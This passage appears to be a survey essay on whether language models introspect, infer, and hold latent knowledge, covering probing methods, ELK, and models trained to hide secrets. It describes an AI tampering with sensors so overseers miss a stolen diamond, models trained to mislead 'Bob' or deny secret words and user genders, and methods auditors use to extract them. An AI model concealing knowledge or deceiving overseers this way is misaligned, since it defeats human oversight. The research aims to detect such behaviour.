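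Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results establish introspection. They argue that a test must be impossible to pass using the input alone and must distinguish a model that represents its own state from one that merely has the state. In one earlier test, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In injection tests, models could not reliably tell tampering with their activations from tampering with the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

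Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report also meets the criteria of grounding and internality and doesn't directly translate the change into an answer. In their test, the model had to identify which of ten tokens they had injected a concept at, or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so it could not use its own earlier text as a clue.

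| Model | Correct token after an injection (%) | Correct "none" without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66 | 88 |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time, and injecting random directions of the same size gave results below that, so the models were not just reacting to the size of the change. However, the test used the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials, so the averages overstate how accurate the models would be on concepts in general. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection. An auditor would want to know what was added, which is harder to report than where the change occurred.

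*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) could appear to introspect while failing this test. By the same standard, if a model outputs "spider" after the question about webs, that is very little evidence of introspection, since anyone who reads the question can work out that the animal is a spider.

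In December, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller 2026) reviewed a year of injection research and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that explanations that don't involve introspection can account for much of the apparent success. The models most likely to be able to introspect are proprietary, and outsiders cannot run these tests on them, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different. Shiller also examines how accurate reports relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. If training encourages such denials, they could be as uninformative as claims to have mental states.

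Showing that a model could report a fact requires less evidence than showing that it can introspect. In the Spanish experiment, the model output "French" after the swap. This was wrong about the passage but matched the altered internal state, so the answer must have depended on that state. The model did not need to represent its own state, because the question was about the passage. Without the swap, it would have output "Spanish", and the answer alone would not have shown whether it came from that internal state or from another reading of the text.

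## Drawing a conclusion versus recalling or copying one

If the prompt about Dallas had mentioned Texas, the model could have copied "Texas" instead of inferring it. The copied "Texas" might be just as readable, as important to the answer and as easy to report as an inferred one, so none of these properties shows that the model inferred anything. Philosophers disagree about what else inference requires, particularly about whether a thinker has to see the premises as reasons.

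### The taking condition

Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian (2012) uses this example in *What is inference?* to ask what happens here besides two beliefs causing a third. He proposes the taking condition: to infer something, thinkers must take their premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that.

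The condition is meant to separate inference from association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a gloomy person who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then always thinks of the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought leads to the second, but the person doesn't treat the fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering. A language model in which "Dallas" and "capital" merely trigger "Austin" would be making a similar association.

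The best-known objection builds on Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks it to also accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise agrees, but now wants a reason to move from A, B and C to Z. Achilles adds another premise to cover that step, then another, and never gets to Z.

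If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, the thinker has to combine it with the premises. That looks like a further inference, which would need a taking of its own. Boghossian replies that some mental states guide us without any inference. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left can act on that intention without reasoning. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, answers that the player does reason, but unconsciously, from "the ball is coming to the left" to "I'll hit a backhand." Smithies also finds the taking condition too demanding. A toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred who is home, without any concept of one thing supporting another. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's original paper, likewise concludes that the condition should be dropped.

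Boghossian excludes machines from inference in this sense because we hold their designers or users, not the machines, responsible for bad reasoning. But he allows that a weaker notion, a transition that depends on the content of the states involved, may describe what people call inference in animals, the visual system and machines. This is enough for asking whether a model worked out Texas, provided we have a way to rule out mere association.

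### Inference without taking

The weaker notion is much older than this debate. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz is often credited with the idea of unconscious inference, although OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces it to Ibn al-Haytham over 800 years earlier. A dark patch in an image might be a shadow, a hole or dark hair, and the visual system settles on an interpretation within about a third of a second, before we are aware of the choice. Helmholtz compared this process to an argument with probable premises, according to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Past experience supplies the general premise, and the conclusion is a guess about what is there.

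Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, agree that inference can be fast and unconscious, but they think it requires more than dependence on content. On their account, a system infers when a built-in rule takes it from representations with one structure to a representation with another, whatever they are about. For example, the rule might take it from "this is F" and "if this is F, it is G" to "this is G". The system doesn't have to believe the rule to follow it, which avoids Carroll's regress. A built-in link from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not count, because it works for only one topic.

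Inferences also respond to evidence in a way that associations don't. If you learned that bananas were really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But if you had spent every evening thinking about the yellow banana you would have for breakfast, you might still keep thinking of yellow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process, but showing them q in the same way did not help with p. A simple association would probably have worked in both directions.

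Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply this distinction to language models and conclude that if the models think at all, they probably only associate. They argue that we can change a model's transitions only in the ways we change associations. Further training on text weakens a link through repeated exposure, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food, and training on human ratings works like reward and punishment. They admit that talking to the model, which might look like giving it reasons, is especially tricky to classify, but they deny that it is rational persuasion.

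Their denial seems to be the weakest step. Suppose a user tells a model that Dallas has become part of Louisiana, and the model then gives "Baton Rouge" as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The weights haven't changed, the answer isn't in the prompt, and a stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not have produced it. The model might have reached the answer through associations with "Louisiana" and "capital", so this wouldn't show that it follows a logical rule, but it would show that the answer depends on a relevant fact, which is much of what we mean by "infer".

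### Four tests

Researchers can test for several marks of inference without first deciding which account is right:

- **The conclusion is not in the input.** Otherwise the model may have copied it.
- **The conclusion depends on every premise.** If someone changes a premise, the conclusion should change to match.
- **The intermediate step comes before the answer.** This applies only to conclusions that take more than one step.
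- **The step works on new combinations.** A model that has memorised particular answers will fail on combinations it has never seen.

The first test is whether the model could have copied the claim itself from the prompt, rather than just a word in it. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Both options were in the prompt, but only words for the appropriate one were strong in the Jacobian lens. Swapping the internal states for the two strategies reversed the model's choice. The prompt didn't say which option was appropriate, so the model couldn't have copied that conclusion from it.

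The gloomy person's thought of suffering is also absent from the input, so a conclusion's absence from the input is, by itself, weak evidence of inference. Tests of the premises and of new combinations do more to rule out association and memory.

### Two-hop questions and their shortcuts

A two-hop question requires two facts, and the answer to the first becomes the subject of the second. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and didn't let them write out any reasoning. They tested whether describing Stevie Wonder made the model recall his name internally, and whether stronger recall made its answer fit better with the information it had stored about him. The evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second, and only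 the first hop improved with model size. For some types of question, though, the models seemed to use both hops in more than 80% of prompts.

A correct answer may also come from a shortcut. If "Superstition" and the name of Stevie Wonder's mother appeared together often enough in the training text, the model could have memorised the pair and answered without identifying the singer. In a follow-up study, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Of the remaining questions for which they knew both facts, the best models still answered about 80% correctly when the middle step was a country, but about 5% when it was a year.

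*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls nearly threefold when direct shortcuts are removed, and calls much of the apparent ability "illusory". That is fair of the original scores, but about a third of the performance remains. The survey also describes neurons that link the first item directly to the last. These neurons can explain why editing a fact stored in a model sometimes doesn't change the answers that should depend on it. For example, if researchers edited a model to place Dallas in Ohio and it still answered "Austin", the answer would fail the test of depending on every premise.

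Models can also fail in the opposite way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models often can recall each fact separately but don't combine them. Even when a model correctly retrieves the middle step, its later layers may not use it. So finding "Stevie Wonder" in the activations shows at most that the model completed the first step.

A test can rule out memorised pairs by putting all the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) does this with seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a year. To answer, a model has to find the right pair of people and then the right year. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Most models stayed close to that, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion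 tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

These results, from November 2026, are surprisingly poor for such a simple question. But they come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and according to the paper, larger models with more training may well do better. Anthropic's models already pass a different test fairly often. Swapping the middle step changed their answers to match, which would not happen if they had only memorised a link between the first and last items.

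A model can use both routes at once, as the Dallas example showed. It seems right to say that the model inferred the state even if the direct route alone would have given the same answer. Researchers could suppress the direct route to investigate whether the answer depended on that inference, which is a separate question.

### Whether the intermediate step comes first

A successful swap of the middle step has another possible explanation. The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", and the direction for "ant" might partly encode "6". Swapping the animals would then change the model's answer directly, without the model using the animal to work out the number of legs.

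To check this, the Jacobian-lens researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer at different layers. If swapping the middle step worked only because it carried some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is better evidence than the order in which words appear in the lens, because it shows where in the network each piece of information affects the output.

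An arithmetic prompt allows a similar check with two intermediate steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens showed none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49. They then rose up the lens's list together and separated about 71% of the way through the network. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached the top in the last layers.

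| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 17 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 × 2 | 42 |
| 3 | 42 + 7 | 49 |

Transplanting activations confirmed that the values affected the calculation at the depths where the lens showed them. The model therefore seems to work through the steps in order, even though traces of all three numbers build up at the same time. It can also do simpler arithmetic without giving an answer. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens, but the model wrote only the sentence.

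One correct arithmetic answer doesn't show that a model has a general method. *Opening the Black Box* describes models that ignore the order of the numbers, as if 7 − 3 and 3 − 7 were the same. Varying the numbers and their order would expose such a heuristic. The arithmetic result may not extend to other models, since Nanda's tests of arithmetic on Qwen failed.

It is also unclear whether layers generally follow the order of the reasoning. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether they do for multi-hop questions and looks for other mechanisms that might explain the answers. If an answer became readable before the middle step, a shortcut might have produced it, or the model might have represented several possible answers and then used the middle step to select one. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the middle step and checking whether the final answer changes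 accordingly, but not by reading the activations alone.

### When a world model is not trivial

Copying and recall also cause trouble for the larger claim that a network contains a "world model", an internal representation of the situation that produced its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, propose criteria for this. Suppose that $w$ is the state of the world, $\alpha$ turns it into the network's input, and $f_1$ turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, can read from them some simplified description $\varphi(w)$ of the world:

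$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

This is easy to satisfy, so they add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could compute it from the output. They also call it "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output.

In the earlier example of deciding whether two numbers differ, a linear probe fails on the input but succeeds one layer later, so the representation is learned. If the network's task is to output whether $x$ and $y$ differ, the representation is not emergent, because the task required it.

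Li and colleagues describe a case that better meets the second condition. A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, not to judge sentiment, had a neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at another made it write negative ones.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some geography and social relations. Researchers can read a map of the world from a language model's activations, but Li and colleagues therefore want more evidence before they accept that the model learned it.

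Taken literally, the condition might even exclude Texas in the Dallas sentence. If the input is a list of numbers marking which token is at each position, some linear function maps the token "Dallas" to "Texas". But a probe trained on the tokens could not find the right state for cities missing from its training examples, whereas a probe trained on the activations might. So whether Texas is excluded depends on whether a simple function only has to exist, or whether someone must also be able to find it without using what the model has learned. The 42 in the arithmetic prompt is a safer case, because no linear function of the separate numbers can multiply a sum by another number that also varies.

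The criteria are useful for judging whether a network has done something impressive, but they are too strict as a general test of inference because they exclude conclusions that are easy to draw. For example, if X's recommender can place someone on the left-right line with a weighted count of the politicians they follow, the line is not "learned" by these criteria. Yet a person who looked at the same list and concluded that the user was conservative would have inferred it.

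### Conclusions formed during training

So far, the premises have been in the prompt or among facts the model had already learned, but a model can also combine evidence scattered across its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. No document identified the city. After training, a model could identify it as Paris and answer further questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

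In other experiments, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function relating them. The ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns.

This is a strong case of inference because the conclusion is not in the later prompt or in any single training document, and one distance would leave many possible cities. It is less clear when the inference happens. Training may have linked the code name to Paris, so that the model only recalls a conclusion it has already formed, or it may have stored the separate distances, which the model combines each time someone asks. The first explanation would be more likely if the activations for the code name already resembled those for "Paris" in the earliest layers, and the second if the resemblance appeared only after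 several layers that drew on the stored distances.

The timing is clearer for X's recommender, because it computes users' positions only in training. If it infers a user's politics at all, it does so then, and someone who examined only the later forward passes would see it retrieve a number.

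## What counts as knowledge in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Someone who relies on a model's predictions may not care whether the model inferred a fact or recalled it, as long as they can find out what the fact is. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, described finding this out as an open problem and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a model knows in some sense but does not state in its output. To judge whether a method has found it, researchers need some idea of what the model knows. They have mostly relied on intuition or trained the knowledge into the model themselves.

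### The vault and the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor, which uses what the camera shows and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

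Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so it seems to know that the diamond is gone, even though nobody could tell this from the predicted video.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers correctly in cases where they are unsure.

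Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that corresponds to the diamond's location and answers from that. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would say.

| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
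| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| An undetectable fake replaces it | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters answer correctly and so have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They disagree about the fake, but people can't correctly label a fake they can't detect. If such a case gets into the data, people will label it "Yes", and training will favour the human simulator.

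People could create better data by tampering with the vault themselves and labelling the results. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would make mistakes on this data. But one that simulates an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still answer correctly and fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues argue that if AI assistants taught people more about the world, people could understand more of these tricks, but some would still be beyond them.

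The human simulator may also be simpler than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are on in each large block and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The complexity of a human simulator grows more slowly, because it needs only the rules by which people infer objects. If the objects are large enough, training that favours simple solutions would select the simulator.

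Rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state would not rule out the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the state but not on what the state represents.

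### What "knows" means in the 2021 problem

A solution would be a model that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows". They give seven informal criteria that together strongly suggest a model knew the better answer:

1. The question is clearly about something in the real world, such as where the diamond is.
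2. The two answers are very different.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people could check.
5. The thing matters to the task the model was trained on, so that the best output depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is reliably correlated with the thing, and this correlation causes the model to do better at its task.
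7. That same feature improves the model's output on the input in question.

A successful probe is not enough to meet the sixth criterion, and the idle units in the hand-built network would fail it. The seventh concerns a single forward pass, so general knowledge of how cameras work would not satisfy it. The fourth is close to reportability, but it requires only that the model could use the words correctly. The fact need not be in verbalizable form at the time.

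Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these seven criteria are necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model could meet all of them and still not really know. They also do not know how to test the criteria on an arbitrary model. They write that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave borderline cases open. Suppose people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while a model represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, should the model say that miasma was present? Christiano and colleagues lean towards yes, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. But they would not count a wrong answer here as a failure, since which answer is right is a philosophical question.

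This vagueness does little harm to their own arguments, which only need clear failures such as the missing diamond. It is a bigger problem for experiments, because researchers scoring a method on a real model need to know what the model knows for each question, and human judgment is least reliable where the method would be most useful.

### Searching for knowledge by its consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find knowledge without labels. Because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a language model's activations that has this kind of consistency. They expected few other features of the model to have it.

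The researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

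$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the second term penalises a probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the direction stands for truth, so Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that made the probe more accurate.

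Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have had knowledge that its answers did not reflect, though this is only one model.

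### Other features that are just as consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss by detecting any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "No" to all others. It would give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$ for "Is Paris in France?" Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe detects whether a question mentions an animal, not whether the answer is true.

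The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS identified the sentiment no better than chance. Many of its 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

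In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but did well on other topics.

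A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but CCS had no way to choose it over something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this to the subtraction step, which removes the wording difference, the most prominent one between the two versions. CCS then implicitly relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

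In the Alice experiment, the probe that seemed to track her stated opinion may instead have detected what the speaker in the text would say. The prompt said that everyone copies Alice's answers, and it ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a model trained to continue text could reasonably represent the speaker's likely answer. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may only have detected whether the two sentiment words matched.

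Their broader argument doesn't depend on this experiment. Representing the beliefs of many people, political groups and cultures helps a model predict text from the internet. Any of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so stricter consistency conditions would probably not distinguish the model's beliefs from the others. A probe that finds the beliefs of a typical person would be a human simulator. Labels would help, but they reflect what people know, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows.

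### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

If researchers can't establish what an ordinary model knows, they can build models whose knowledge they have a good idea of. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, the model accepts 23 + 45 = 68 for Alice, but for Bob it accepts 78, whose first digit is one too high. In a geography task, the model labels a city as being in the northern hemisphere for Bob if the city lies east of Greenwich. Training eight base models on each of 12 such tasks produced 96 quirky models.

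The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check only simple cases and the model's answers to the others are unreliable. They measured success as a share of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

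The best probes, trained with labels on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. They recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those used in training. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained, as its inventors intended, on all the questions.

The tasks differ in whether the model needs the truth to produce Bob's answer. In the addition task, the true sum is useful because Bob's answer is a modification of it. In the geography task, the model needs only the longitude. Yet the best probes recovered 92% of the gap on geography and 81% on addition, so the model seems to represent which hemisphere a city is in even when it doesn't need this to answer. Whether that counts as knowing depends on whether knowledge has to affect the answer on that occasion.

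Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector that flags unusual patterns in the probes' outputs, without showing it any wrong answers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on tasks where the models had barely learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so it was probably not just detecting the name. Such a detector could warn people that something is wrong with an answer without showing them the right answer.

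### Models trained to keep a secret

A model can also withhold a fact, rather than state a falsehood as quirky models do. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each version had its own secret word, which never appeared in its prompt or training data. The training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses, so the model had to infer the word from the hints.

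The researchers then tried to recover the word with several methods, including a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which applies the model's final weight matrix directly to activations from an earlier layer.

| Method | Found the word in at least one of ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking for it | 0 |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5 |
| Starting the model's answer with "My secret word is" | 15 |
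| The same, after three turns of the game | 70 |
| Letting another model guess from the hints | 95 |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35 |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55 |

The best method needed no access to the model's internal states. The model never said the word, but the word could be inferred from its hints. This is good evidence that the hints depended on the word, and it makes Taboo an easy test for methods meant to find information that a model's output doesn't reveal.

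In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added two models whose secrets are harder to guess from ordinary conversation. One follows an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and never reveals the instruction's contents. The other answers every question as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, and denies knowing the user's gender. Its 500 main training examples never state the gender, so this model also has to infer its secret during training.

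The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that require the secret, such as choosing between two answers when the right one depends on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret stated in the prompt. When the prompt left out the secret, the original models scored at or near chance.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret, knowing what kind of secret to look for. When the trained model was asked directly about its secret, two methods let the auditor guess the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. One was to write the start of the trained model's answer, and the other was to have that model write the user's next message. Information from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

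Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without accessing its secret, so the secret is present in the activations only some of the time. The weights store it the whole time. An auditor who finds no trace of the secret in the activations during a single refusal therefore cannot conclude that the model doesn't know it.

### Whether a model knows what it applies

These tests assume that a model knows any fact it consistently acts on, and searching the activations for secrets also assumes that the model must represent a fact to act on it. Judging knowledge by action is a sensible starting point because we often judge people's knowledge this way, and because it excludes information in units that don't affect the model's behavior.

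But a model can act as if a fact were true without representing that fact. The model that treats its users as women could have learned a general preference for answers typical of women, or many separate habits about health, clothes and so on. New test questions rule out memorised answers, but not a general preference. The same preference might even lead the model to complete "The user's gender is" with "female", since that word is associated with women. A better test would be to replace one internal state with its male counterpart. If this changed the health advice, the clothing advice and the completed sentence together, that state would probably represent the user's gender.

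*MechELK* (2026) adds a causal check of this general kind. It first locates representations that may carry knowledge, then tests whether they have a causal role or only correlate with the answer, and finally tries to bring the knowledge into the output. It identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer is wrong or evasive. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because a model that answers wrongly may not know the answer, so a method that found knowledge in every such case would be suspect.

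What the researchers call knowledge can also be false. The gender model treats every user as a woman, including the men, because nothing in the prompt affects its secret. In ordinary speech that is an assumption, not knowledge. Calling it knowledge does little harm in an experiment about finding secrets, but an auditor who extracts "the user is female" has learned only the assumption the model acts on, which may be wrong about the user. The vault's owner needs to know where the diamond is, so for that purpose the predictor must also be right.

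The criterion may also be too strict. A quirky model uses a city's true hemisphere whenever Alice asks a geography question, but it may not use it at all when Bob asks. It seems natural to say that the model knows the hemisphere in both cases and uses it only for Alice. That is a claim about the model's weights, so it leaves open whether the hemisphere played any part in the answer to Bob.

### Planted secrets and knowledge that models form themselves

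How researchers plant a secret affects how easy it is to find. In an earlier draft of their October study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to the models' secrets. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made methods that read Taboo's activations unrealistically effective. To prevent this, they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Mallen and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. They had made most of their quirky models with a light form of training that restricts how the weights can change. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probes recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same set of models under the lighter training.

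Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets a model acquires over long and varied training may be spread more widely through the network. The quirky models are more natural in one respect, since they had presumably learned some geography and arithmetic before anyone trained them to mislead Bob. But the training on Alice's questions also rewarded correct answers, which could have made the truth easier to read.

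People already have words for every planted secret, such as "gold" or "female". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Researchers who plant a secret avoid most of this difficulty, because they know which concept to look for. A predictor that represents the vault in unfamiliar terms might have no single state for "the diamond is gone", and a method that finds secret words could fail completely.

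*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, instead of reading the activations with an outside tool. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states and can draw on everything the model has learned, which might help with unfamiliar concepts. But access alone does not ensure translation rather than simulation. If people have to check the persona's answers during training, it could still learn to say what they would believe.

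Unstated steps, such as Texas in the Dallas example, have the opposite limitation. Researchers did not plant the fact, but the model also had no reason to hide it. A closer match to the diamond would be a fact that a model learned by itself and denies when asked, even though it correctly predicts the fact's consequences. Researchers would then have to show that the predictions depend on the fact, because they could not cite their own training data as proof that the model knew it.

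## When an internal state counts as a belief

A model that treats every user as a woman might believe that its male users are women, so a state can be a belief without being accurate. Two cases from philosophy suggest that a state can also be a belief without affecting behaviour, and can affect behaviour without being a belief, although effect on behaviour seems more relevant than accuracy.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the rival's play, since an opponent could expect to chase its queen around the board. But no part of the program represented "get the queen out early". The habit came from the combined effect of rules about other things. We can therefore predict a system well by attributing an attitude to it even when it has no state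 with that content for a probe to find or ablation to remove.

In 1978, Stephen Stich described states that guide behaviour without being beliefs, which he called subdoxastic. Speakers of a language follow rules of grammar that most of them cannot state, so their brains presumably store those rules in some form. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a certain rule, and the speaker believes that if that rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. The speaker still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The stored rule helps the speaker produce and understand sentences, but it doesn't combine with the speaker's beliefs, and the speaker has no conscious access to it.

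### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal marker of truth, by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree. They propose four conditions that such a marker should meet to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, what a probe reads from the marker is mostly true.
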